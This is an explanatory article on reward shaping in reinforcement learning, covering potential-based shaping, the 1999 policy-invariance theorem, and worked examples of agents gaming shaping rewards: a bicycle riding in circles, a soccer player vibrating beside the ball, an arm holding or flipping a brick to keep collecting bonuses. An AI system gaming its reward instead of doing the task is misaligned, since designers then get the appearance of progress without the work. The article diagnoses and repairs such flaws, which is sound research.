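# How shaping rewards create exploits in reinforcement learning, and how to diagnose and repair them

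## What is a shaping reward, and when does it leave the task unchanged?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Reward shaping adds extra rewards or penalties to the ones that define the task, so that the program learns faster. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the practice to B. F. Skinner's 1938 work on conditioning and to later work on training physical robots. Shaping often helps, but it can fail in a characteristic way, when the program finds how to collect the extra reward without doing the task. In 1998, for example, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle did this by riding in circles.

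### The vocabulary, in a corridor

A learning program, or agent, starts in cell 0 of a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. At each step it goes left or right, except that going left in cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5, the goal, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. Every other move earns 0. The cell the agent occupies is the state, and a rule for choosing an action in each state is a policy. The best policy in this corridor is "always go right". The states, the actions, the rewards and the rules for how actions change the state make up a Markov decision process.

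We compare policies by their return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards multiplied by higher powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first step counts in full, a reward on the second is multiplied by 0.9, and a reward on the third by 0.81. The straight walk enters the goal on its fifth step, so its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An agent that bumps into the wall ten times and then walks straight gets about 0.23. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when an episode never ends, and it favours policies that reach the goal sooner. Most tasks involve some chance, so the optimal policy is the one with the highest average return.

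The agent starts without knowing where the reward is. Until it first reaches cell 5, every reward it receives is 0, so it has no grounds for preferring one action to another. This hardly matters with six cells, but it matters a great deal in longer tasks. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) shows this with a chain task in which one of two actions moves the agent a step along the chain, the other ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. An agent without information picks at random, and the number of episodes it needs before its first success grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If success takes twenty correct moves in a row, it needs an average of 2²⁰ episodes, about a million.

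Designers therefore add intermediate rewards to guide the agent. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses a navigation task in which the agent has 13 moves, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. The agent explores with the common "ε-greedy" method, usually taking the action that looks best so far and occasionally taking a random one. When only reaching the goal earns a reward, the number of samples the agent needs is of the order of A to the power H, where A is the number of actions and H the number of moves. With four directions, that is 4¹³, or about 67 million. If there is also a small reward every few steps along the shortest path, the agent can improve by getting only the next few moves right. With a reward every three steps, it has 4³ = 64 combinations to try at a time.

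The breadcrumb is a shaping reward. In the usual notation, R is the base reward, which defines the task, F is the shaping reward, and the agent trains on R + F. As Bahrpeyma stresses, the designer still judges the finished policy by R alone. Everything that can go wrong with shaping comes from this difference between training on R + F and judging by R.

### Potential-based shaping

One form of F closes that gap. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, usually an estimate of how near the state is to success. The shaping reward for a move from state s to state s′ is then

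F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, let Φ be minus one tenth of the distance to the goal. Cell 0 has potential −0.5, cell 1 has −0.4, cell 4 has −0.1 and the goal has 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is positive for steps toward the goal and negative for steps away from it. For example, a step from cell 0 to cell 1 earns 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.5 = 0.14, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.4 = −0.05.

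The important property appears when one adds up F over a whole episode. For three moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The sum telescopes in the same way for any number of moves. After T moves the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent began, where it ended and how many moves it took, but not on the route. If the episode runs forever, the end term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, the end term is zero. In both cases the shaping contributes exactly −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent's first move.

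So every policy's return changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. The straight walk down the corridor collects 0.5 in shaping rewards on top of its 0.66. An agent that steps forward, steps back and then walks to the goal also collects 0.5. So does an agent that bumps into the wall forever. Each bump earns 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.05, and the discounted sum is 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, but this agent never gets the reward at the goal. Moves around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards even when F has the potential-based form, but a policy can't raise its total by looping. Bahrpeyma warns that this point is commonly misstated.

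The value of an action in a state is the return an agent can expect from taking that action and then following its policy. Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same Φ(s), so the differences between their values stay the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that this holds for every policy, not only the best one. So even when training stops short of the exact optimum, as it usually does, a policy whose return is within 0.01 of the best under R + F is also within 0.01 of the best under R.

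Shaping can help even when it leaves the ranking unchanged, because it gives the agent information earlier. Suppose the designer could set Φ equal to the best return obtainable from each cell (1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2, and so on), with 0 at the goal. Every step right would then earn exactly 0 under R + F, and every step left would earn a negative amount, such as −0.19 from cell 4. The agent could find the best policy by looking one step ahead. Nobody has that function in advance, or there would be nothing to learn, but a rough estimate can be used instead. Klassen describes one for a grid in which each step earns −1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The estimate is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward for the remaining trip.

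In a finite episode, the end term vanishes only if the last state has potential 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where ignoring this condition makes the agent prefer the wrong goal. The agent can end the episode in either of two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. The potential of the state the agent leaves is the same for both moves, so it can be left out of the comparison. The agent then gets 1000γ for entering the first goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the first goal whenever γ exceeds 10/99, which is true of almost every discount factor used in practice. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, including states where the agent runs out of time, fixes the problem.

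### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this form is sufficient and, in a particular sense, necessary for policy invariance, which means that R and R + F have the same optimal policies. It is sufficient because, if F is potential-based, the telescoping sum preserves the optimal policies for any base reward and any transition rules, the rules by which actions lead from state to state. It is necessary in the sense that, if F is not potential-based, there exist some transition rules and some base reward for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

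Bahrpeyma describes the necessity result as showing that no form other than the potential-based one is guaranteed to be safe for all transition dynamics. It does not prove that every other shaping reward corrupts the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that the original result fits a designer who knows "absolutely nothing" about how the environment responds to actions, though it also proves a version for designers with certain kinds of partial knowledge. For someone working with one fixed environment, a shaping reward that isn't potential-based is a risk to check.

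As a check, we can replace the potential-based term in the corridor with a flat bonus for each step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. No potential function yields this F, because a step right and a step back left leave the agent with a bonus that nothing cancels. The table gives the discounted totals for three ways of behaving, with γ = 0.9.

| Behaviour, starting in cell 0 | R alone | R + potential-based F | R + 0.2 per step right | R + 0.3 per step right |
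|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.66 | 1.16 | 1.48 | 1.88 |
| Bump into the wall ten times, then walk to the goal | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Walk to cell 4, then pace between cells 3 and 4 forever | 0 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.96 |

With a bonus of 0.2, the straight walk is still the best policy, but with a bonus of 0.3 the agent does better by stopping one cell short of the goal and pacing. The switch comes at a bonus of about 0.27. This threshold depends on the corridor and the base reward. If the goal paid 0.5 instead of 1, a bonus of 0.2 would already make pacing the best policy. If the floor sloped so that the agent could never step back, a bonus of any size would be safe, since the agent could collect it only by walking to the goal. The formula for F is the same in all of these cases, so one cannot tell whether it changes the best policy by inspecting F alone.

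### Exploits, harmless distortions and learning traps

Pacing under the 0.3 bonus is a shaping exploit, meaning behaviour that scores higher than completing the task under R + F but lower under R alone. Pacing is the best policy for the reward the agent trained on, so a stronger learning algorithm or a longer training run would only find it more reliably. Fixing the exploit requires changing the reward.

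The 0.2 bonus is a harmless distortion because it changes the returns but not which policy is best. It does reorder some of the poorer policies. Pacing forever now returns 1.31 and dawdling before finishing returns 0.51, although dawdling before finishing is clearly better under R. A harmless distortion can also help the agent learn. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) reports on a chain of states with the goal at the far end, where ε-greedy exploration is exponentially slow if only the goal gives a reward. With a penalty of 1 in every other state, ε-greedy found the goal about as quickly as the purpose-built explorer that the paper introduces. The quickest route remains the best one under this penalty if reaching the goal is the only way to end it. Whether a term is harmless depends on the environment, though, and the reordering of poorer policies is a reason for some caution,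 since an agent whose training stops early may settle on one that the bonus has promoted.

A learning trap is a poor policy that training settles on although a better one exists under the same reward. The optimal policy is the one the designer wants, but the agent fails to learn it. In one version of the breadcrumb task, the crumbs lead away from the goal. The goal still gives the higher reward, but an agent that has learned to follow the crumbs would need exponentially many episodes to discover it. *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a chain of N states. The agent starts next to a state that gives a reward of 1/1000, and a state at the far end gives a reward of 1. Random exploration takes 2^(N−2) steps on average to reach the far end, about 268 million for a chain of 30. Long before that, the agent has found the small reward and learned to prefer it. The small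 reward is part of the base task in that experiment, but a designer who added one as a hint would create the same difficulty.

Exploits and traps can look the same from outside, since in both cases the agent ignores the goal and collects smaller rewards. They call for opposite responses, because better exploration can free an agent from a trap but only makes it more certain to find an exploit.

The 1999 theorem doesn't rule out traps, because it covers which policies are best, not whether training will find them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad Φ can slow learning arbitrarily and, in the extreme, direct exploration away from the useful parts of the environment, even though the optimal policies stay the same. Bahrpeyma recounts a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that helps explain why. For agents that keep their value estimates in a table, training with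 potential-based shaping is equivalent to training without it but with Φ as the initial estimate of each state's value. A good Φ therefore gives the agent a head start, but if Φ is bad, the agent has to correct wrong estimates and may run out of training time before it does.

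## Why does an agent ride in circles when approach is paid and retreat is free?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent first to keep a simulated bicycle upright, and then to do so while riding to a goal 1000 metres away. The agent rode in circles during the second task, after the researchers added a reward for riding towards the goal.

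### The bicycle experiment

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the simulator. At each time step the agent receives the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, the angle of the handlebars and the speed at which they are turning. It then chooses one of nine combinations of how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight sideways. The simulated front fork is vertical, which simplified the equations of motion but made the bicycle harder to ride.

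The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step, it adjusts the old estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. It also applies part of this correction to earlier choices, with less for the older ones, so a fall lowers the estimates for the whole series of moves that led to it. The parameter λ controls how far back the correction reaches.

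In the balancing task, the agent received −1 for falling and 0 at every other step. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 for this task and counts it as solved when the agent stays up for 1000 seconds, during which it rides 2.8 kilometres. In the run illustrated in Randløv's Danish article, the longest of the first 151 rides covered only 7 metres. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1000 seconds.

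Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded their agent for riding a bicycle towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm observed that their reward function rewarded this behaviour, and that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle.

A circle of radius 20 metres around the starting point, which is 1000 metres from the goal, takes the bicycle from 1020 metres away to 980 metres away and back. On each lap, the agent is rewarded for moving 40 metres closer to the goal and then moves 40 metres away without a penalty. Many later retellings place the circles around the goal, but a bicycle on a circle centred on the goal would stay at the same distance and earn no reward for progress.

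### The profit in a lap

The simplest formula that fits this description is

F = max(0, d − d′),

where d is the distance to the goal before a step and d′ the distance after it. The agent earns 1 for each metre gained and 0 for each metre lost.

Suppose an agent on a straight line starts 10 metres from a goal worth 100, and each step takes it one metre in or out. If it alternates between stepping in and stepping out, it earns 1 on the first step, 0 on the second, 1 on the third and so on. Its discounted total is

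1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).

If it walks straight to the goal, it earns 1 on each of ten steps and another 100 on the tenth, for a total of

(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) + 100γ⁹.

At γ = 0.99, the agent earns about 50 by alternating and about 101 by walking straight, so it does better by finishing. At γ = 0.999, it earns about 500 by alternating and about 109 by walking straight, so the same reward becomes exploitable. Designers often raise γ to make an agent plan further ahead, and here that change alone would create the exploit.

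How much must the goal be worth to prevent this? The critical decision comes one metre from the goal. There the agent can finish and earn 1 + G, where G is the reward at the goal. Or it can step back and pace in and out forever, earning 0, then 1, then 0, and so on, for a total of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²). Finishing is better when

G > γ/(1 − γ²) − 1.

This condition does not depend on the starting distance, because if finishing is better at the last metre, walking straight in is better from anywhere on the line. For γ near 1, the threshold is roughly 1/(2(1 − γ)) − 1, so dividing 1 − γ by ten raises the threshold about tenfold.

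| Discount factor | Alternate at the start forever | Walk to the last metre, then pace forever | Walk straight to a goal worth 100 | Break-even goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 54.1 | 100.9 | 48.7 |
| 0.995 | 100.3 | 104.2 | 105.4 | 98.7 |
| 0.999 | 500.3 | 504.2 | 109.1 | 498.7 |

With a goal worth 100, alternating becomes the better strategy just above γ = 0.995. Limiting episode length has a similar effect to discounting. With no discounting and a limit of 1000 steps, an agent that alternates earns 500, while one that walks straight to the goal earns 110.

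The in-and-out walk is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of states that returns to its start and earns a net gain on every lap. If a lap takes L steps and its rewards, discounted to the start of the lap, add up to g, then repeating it forever is worth g/(1 − γᴸ). For laps that are short compared with 1/(1 − γ) steps, this is close to the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The size of the lap then hardly matters, because ten steps in and ten steps out earn the same average as one in and one out, half a unit per step.

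### Was circling the bicycle's best policy?

Circling earned a reward, but riding straight to the goal should have earned more for a long time. In each lap of a circle of radius r, the bicycle rides 2πr metres and gains 2r metres of approach, or about 0.32 metres per metre ridden. Riding straight gains a full metre per metre ridden until the bicycle arrives, which takes about six minutes at 2.8 metres per second. Circling would take about 19 minutes to collect the same undiscounted progress reward. This comparison excludes any reward for reaching the goal.

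The agent probably did not look far enough ahead to circle in order to make the progress rewards last. *Model-Free Least Squares Policy Iteration* used a bicycle simulation based on Randløv and Alstrøm's, with a time step of 0.01 seconds. With steps that short, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward ten seconds away to about 0.004% of its value. If the agent in the circling experiment had a similar time step and discount factor, turning towards the goal and riding straight would have been better even under the flawed reward.

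On those assumptions, the circling was closer to a learning trap than to an optimal exploit. The physical stability that Randløv and Alstrøm mention would have made circling easy to learn, and because retreat was free, nothing pushed the agent to stop. Riding straight was apparently difficult. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) mentions a reinforcement learning approach, probably this one, that still could not ride in a straight line after 1700 practice rides.

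A far-sighted agent that had fully optimised the same reward would first have collected the progress reward on the way to the goal and then looped nearby without finishing, like the agent in the table's third column. Loops near the goal would therefore suggest that the agent had found the best policy for a bad reward. This agent circled the start instead, which suggests that it had also failed to find that policy.

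### Charging for retreat

The obvious repair is to drop the maximum and use F = d − d′, so that a metre of retreat costs as much as a metre of approach earns. The original formula is the sum of this symmetric term and a second one:

max(0, d − d′) = (d − d′) + max(0, d′ − d).

The one-sided reward is the sum of two parts: a symmetric reward, which penalizes retreat as much as it rewards approach, and a bonus of one unit for each metre ridden away from the goal. Ignoring discounting, the symmetric part adds up to zero around any closed loop, so all of the net reward from a lap comes from the bonus for retreating.

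Klassen's slides on Ng and colleagues illustrate the repair with a bicycle on a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Adding 3 for each move toward the goal makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and by repeating this without limit it can collect more than any finite reward at the goal. The repair is to also subtract 3 for each step back, so that stepping forward and back totals −2, the same as two moves in the original task.

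Lowering the bonus below 2 would also have removed the net gain from circling in this example, because a lap of two moves incurs 2 in step penalties. A per-step penalty in the base reward can therefore make a one-sided bonus safe, but only if the bonus is small enough.

Lagoudakis and Parr used a symmetric shaping term on the bicycle. Their agent earned 0.01 for each metre it moved closer to the goal and lost 0.01 for each metre it moved away. The bicycle started 1 kilometre from the goal, facing at a right angle to it. Successful policies usually reached the goal after riding about 1 kilometre, so their paths were nearly straight. In a sample run, bicycles that had passed through the goal looped back for a second pass.

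This does not isolate the effect of penalizing retreat, because much else differed from the 1998 experiment. Lagoudakis and Parr used a different algorithm that learned from a fixed set of short, random rides, added a second shaping term based on the change in the square of the bicycle's lean, and chose a discount factor of 0.8. They admitted to "some slight unease" about the amount of shaping and adjustment they had needed. To check that the shaping had not solved the problem for the agent, they reran some experiments with a discount factor of 0, so that only the immediate reward counted, and the bicycle crashed at once every time.

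### The missing discount factor

The symmetric term is still not quite potential-based. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, then d − d′ equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s), whereas the theorem of 1999 requires γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). We can write the term without γ as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) preserves the ranking of policies. The remaining term, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), adds a reward or penalty at every step that depends on the state the agent reaches, and it can change the ranking.

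On the straight line the effect is tiny. At γ = 0.99, an agent that alternates gains 1 for stepping in and loses a discounted 0.99 for stepping back. Each lap nets 0.01, before further discounting, because the reward comes one step before the penalty. Over an infinite number of laps the total is 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.5, which is too small to distract the agent from a goal worth 100.

The leftover matters more when the agent has to take a detour to reach the goal. Suppose the agent again starts 10 metres from the goal, but a wall blocks the direct path one metre before the goal. The agent can walk nine steps to the wall and stay there, or it can go around the wall by walking 25 steps away from the goal and then 35 steps back towards it. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, and γ = 0.99.

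| Policy | Base reward alone | With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | With Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the wall and stay | 0 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Take the detour to the goal | 5.5 | 15.5 | 6.4 |

With potential-based shaping, both policies gain the same 10 and the detour remains better by 5.5. Without the γ, the agent does better by standing at the wall, because the penalties for walking away come before the rewards for coming back, which are discounted more. The leftover is a penalty at every step, proportional to the agent's distance from the goal. It adds up to about 9.2 on the detour and only 1.4 at the wall. The detour would be better only if the goal were worth more than about 14.

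Raising γ to 0.999 fixes this case, since the detour then earns about 18.3 and the wall about 9.0. With a one-sided reward, raising γ makes the problem worse because each lap becomes more valuable. The formulas with and without the discount factor are the same at γ = 1.

Omitting γ can cause a second problem when the designer also follows the correct rule that the potential should be 0 wherever an episode ends. Suppose a designer keeps Φ positive by setting it to 100 minus the distance to the goal in metres, but sets it to 0 at the goal itself. Φ is 99 one metre from the goal, so entering the goal from there gives a shaping reward of −99. In the potential-based form, an agent that paces near the goal forever also loses 99 in total, through small penalties at each step, so any positive goal reward still makes finishing better. Without γ in the shaping term, those penalties disappear. If the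 agent still discounts future rewards at γ = 0.99, pacing loses only about 0.5 in total, and the agent will finish only if the goal reward is more than about 98.5.

Lagoudakis and Parr's bicycle had neither problem, although their shaping term had no γ and their discount factor was low. Nothing blocked the way to the goal, and the leftover penalty shrank as the bicycle approached, so it also encouraged riding toward the goal.

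### One-sided terms in recent work

Some designers still reward approach without penalizing retreat, but add other protections. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trains an agent to move between street-level panoramas towards a goal. The agent reaches the goal when it is within 100 metres, but it can collect early rewards from 200 metres, provided it is getting closer. These rewards grow as the distance shrinks, so a panorama 150 metres away earns half the goal reward.

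With that condition alone, the agent could still step back and approach again. Two approaches to a panorama 150 metres away would earn it as much as reaching the goal. The designers therefore let each panorama give its early reward only once, and they say the restrictions are meant to stop the agent from harvesting early rewards around the goal. They acknowledge that a longer path can still earn slightly more by passing more panoramas. Partly for this reason, their results count only the rewards at the goal.

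*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) uses the one-sided formula itself. The agent controls a simulated robot arm that must reach a target behind two pillars. It earns a reward of 1 per metre of progress, and Hao does not penalise retreat, so that the shaping term stays compatible with detours that temporarily lead away from the target. Potential-based shaping would also be compatible with these detours, although the agent would receive a negative reward at the start of each one.

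Circling lowers the agent's total reward in Hao's experiment, even though the progress reward looks exploitable in isolation. The arm moves at most 0.05 metres per step, so a lap of one step in and one step out earns at most 0.05 in progress reward. Each step carries a fixed penalty of 0.05, or 0.10 per lap. The agent also receives a penalty at every step equal to its distance from the target, which adds about 0.11 per lap just outside the 0.03-metre success radius. The net loss is about 0.16 per lap, and the progress reward would have to be more than four times as large for the lap to break even.

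The arm would have a reason to finish even without those penalties. Reaching the target earns a bonus of 5, which is 100 times the most that one step of progress can earn. The ratio is the same as in the straight-line example, so the bonus is again worth more than pacing forever if the discount factor is below 0.995, and Hao's is 0.99. At 0.999, pacing forever would be worth more, but each episode ends after 100 steps, so the arm could move closer only 50 times and collect at most 2.5.

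So the experiment has several independent protections, and a designer who copied only the progress formula would get none of them. The progress term also contributed little here. When Hao removed it, the arm reached the target without a collision in 93.7% of trials at the pillar size used in training, compared with 94.3% with it.

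## Why do agents keep collecting a bonus instead of finishing the task?

Many shaping rewards depend on events rather than distance. A designer might give an agent a bonus each time it passes a checkpoint, touches a ball or picks up a block, because a successful run includes those events. Other bonuses reward an activity, such as moving fast. An agent can farm a bonus, collecting it repeatedly instead of finishing the task, if it can undo or repeat the event, it gets the bonus each time, and finishing would end the bonuses.

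### A checkpoint that pays on every visit

Suppose a delivery robot walks along a corridor with a checkpoint on the way to a door. The robot earns 1 every time it enters the checkpoint. The door is ten steps past the checkpoint, and delivering a parcel there earns 20 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99, and we count time from when the robot first enters the checkpoint.

If the robot goes straight to the door, it earns 1 + 0.99¹⁰ × 20, or about 19.1. If it steps off the checkpoint and back on forever, it earns the bonus on every second step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.3. The reward for delivering the parcel would have to exceed about 54.5 to make going to the door the better choice.

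In general, let b be the bonus, L the number of steps between one payment and the next, G the reward for finishing and D the number of steps from the checkpoint to the finish. Farming is better when

b/(1 − γᴸ) > b + γᴰG.

The table shows what happens to the two policies when the designer changes one rule at a time.

| Rules | Keep collecting | Go to the door |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 50.3 | 19.1 |
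| The bonus returns only after the robot has gone three steps away | 17.1 | 19.1 |
| The robot cannot walk back to the checkpoint | 1.0 | 19.1 |
| The checkpoint pays only once per episode | 1.0 | 19.1 |
| The episode continues after the delivery, and the robot can walk back and collect | 50.3 | 60.2 |

In the last row, the robot delivers the parcel first and then returns to the checkpoint to collect bonuses. This is wasteful, but the parcel arrives on time. In the original version, the robot avoided the door only because going through it ended the bonuses.

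The second row shows that lap size matters with an event bonus, whereas it hardly mattered with the progress rewards in the bicycle experiment. The bonus is the same however long the lap is, so the agent earns more by making the lap as short as possible. In the corridor, farming earns 50.3 with a lap of two steps, 25.4 with four and 17.1 with six. The designer can therefore remove the incentive to farm by making repetition slow enough, without making it impossible.

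A time limit can make farming harder to notice. Suppose there is no discounting, but the episode stops 100 steps after the robot first enters the checkpoint. Going straight to the door now earns 21, and collecting until the end earns 51. Collecting for 90 steps and then leaving for the door earns 66, made up of 46 bonuses and the 20 for the delivery. A robot that can observe the time would therefore deliver every parcel at the last possible moment. Its success rate would be 100%, and the designer would notice the problem only by checking how long each delivery took.

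Bonuses for activity are easier to exploit because the agent doesn't have to undo anything to earn them again. If it earns 0.1 for each step it moves and the discount factor is 0.99, it can collect a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 by moving forever in any direction. Survival bonuses are even easier to collect, since any action that keeps the episode going earns them.

### The soccer player that vibrated beside the ball

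In the best-known example of an agent repeating a very short loop to collect a bonus, a soccer-playing robot earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) retells this example from Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper.

The checkpoint formula shows why vibrating would be attractive. Touching the ball is like entering the checkpoint, and the quickest way to touch it again is to move away by the smallest possible amount and come back. A good kick delays the next reward because the player has to run after the ball. The designer presumably added the reward because a team needs the ball to score, but it discourages passing and shooting. The reward is not potential-based, and Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to that flaw.

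*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes no vibrating player, though later writers often credit the story to David Andre and Astro Teller. The two entered Darwin United, a team of simulated players, in the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. They used genetic programming rather than reinforcement learning. In genetic programming, a computer repeatedly varies and recombines programs and favours those that score well. Programs are selected for their score much as reinforcement learning agents are trained to increase their return, so a badly designed score can cause the same kind of failure.

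Andre and Teller's scoring rules would have made vibrating nearly worthless. In a longer version of the paper, they explain that a player improved its kicking score only if it kicked the ball and saw it roll just out of kicking range. If the player had a chance to kick and didn't, its kicking score got worse. The kicking score could change a player's overall score by no more than a hundredth of a point, while each goal was worth a full point, up to a limit of ten. They scaled every item on their list to outweigh all the less important items combined, so the smaller items had almost no influence once a team had learned to score goals.

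The requirement that the ball roll away looks like a response to a player that had tapped the ball without moving it, but this is a guess. The evidence for the vibrating player is Ng and colleagues' account, and retellings of such stories are unreliable in their details. Forbes and colleagues, among others, place the bicycle's circles near the goal.

Designers of newer soccer agents have also made goals worth far more than the hints. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a weight of 1000 to scoring a goal, 0.1 to the player's forward speed and 0.05 to its speed towards the ball. The forward-speed reward is an activity bonus that a player could earn by running in circles. But at a speed of 1, the player would have to run for 10,000 steps to earn as much as one goal gives, without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.999, running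 forever would be worth only 100.

A large ratio of this kind protects against an exploit, but an agent that has never scored may still settle on running in circles for the small rewards. Andre and Teller reduced this risk by first testing each team on an empty field. A team that could score there within 30 seconds then played against players that stood still and kicked, and after that against the winners of the 1997 tournament.

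### The arm that would not let go of the brick

An agent can also keep collecting a bonus by staying in a state that gives the bonus on every step. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem with a simulated robot arm. The arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. In the published version of the reward, the arm earned 0.125 when its fingers were near the first brick, 0.25 when it held the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked.

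The arm earned these rewards on every step. Popov and colleagues report that policies with an average return above 100 could stack the bricks reliably, and a return that high would be impossible if the arm earned the 1 for stacking only once. The arm therefore kept earning reward after it finished the task, at 1 per step instead of 0.25.

Even so, one agent that Popov and colleagues trained while designing the reward did not stack the brick. Stacking would have meant losing the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. The published rewards, which may differ from those used at the time, show how this could happen. The arm earns 0.25 per step for holding the brick and 1 per step once the brick is stacked. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 110 steps left, and placing it takes 5 steps during which the arm earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, the arm earns 27.5 if it keeps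 holding the brick and 105 if it stacks successfully. If a failed attempt earns nothing more, the arm should try only when its chance of success is above 27.5/105, or about 26%.

An arm early in training would succeed much less often than that, so it earns more reward by holding on to the brick. But as long as it holds on, it gets no practice at stacking. Stacking is still the best policy on these numbers, so the arm's failure to stack is a learning trap, not an exploit.

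Popov and colleagues' comparison of several rewards fits this explanation. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm made no progress. When they added the reward for grasping, it slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reward for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much faster, but it got no further. It learned the whole task only after they added rewards that varied smoothly with distance, including one that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 per step as the arm carried the brick towards the stacking position.

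That last addition increased the reward for holding the brick. An arm that held it just above the other brick for 110 steps could now earn up to 55, so by the calculation above, letting go would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 52% chance of success. The new reward still made learning easier, which suggests that the reward for holding was not the main obstacle. It probably helped by bringing the brick to a place where a clumsy release could succeed.

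Popov and colleagues also left the rewards alone and changed where episodes began. When some episodes started with the brick already in the arm's grip, some agents learned to stack with only the rewards for grasping and stacking. In another experiment, episodes started with the arm at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. The arm learned to stack within a million steps with no shaping reward at all. This is consistent with a trap, since changing the agent's experience was enough to free it.

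### The flipped brick and other bonuses that need no loop

Another of Popov and colleagues' agents earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. This worked because the program measured the brick's position from the wrong reference point. Popov and colleagues do not say where that point was, but later retellings usually put it on the underside of the brick.

If that is right, the arm can earn the reward by flipping the brick over. Suppose the brick is 4 centimetres tall and the reward depends on the height of its underside. When the brick lies on the table the right way up, its underside is at height 0. When the brick is upside down, its underside is at 4 centimetres, which is above the 3-centimetre threshold. The arm can then let go and do nothing for the rest of the episode while it earns 0.25 per step. If it flips the brick by step 20, it collects 32.5.

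According to the designers' description of the grasping reward, the brick can be 3 centimetres above the table only if the arm is holding it. With the wrong reference point, this was no longer true. The designer has to correct the measurement. Making the bonus harder to repeat would not help, because the arm isn't repeating anything.

With the published rewards, a finished stack would still earn much more than a flipped brick, so flipping would be another trap. But if the task had been only to lift the brick, flipping would have been an exploit. Flipping earns as much per step as lifting and is probably easier to learn, and an agent that flips the brick early enough would score higher than one that lifts it later.

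Popov and colleagues describe another failure, in which the arm picked up the brick but held it in a way that made stacking impossible. The measurement was correct this time, but every grasp earned the same reward, whether or not it allowed the arm to stack the brick.

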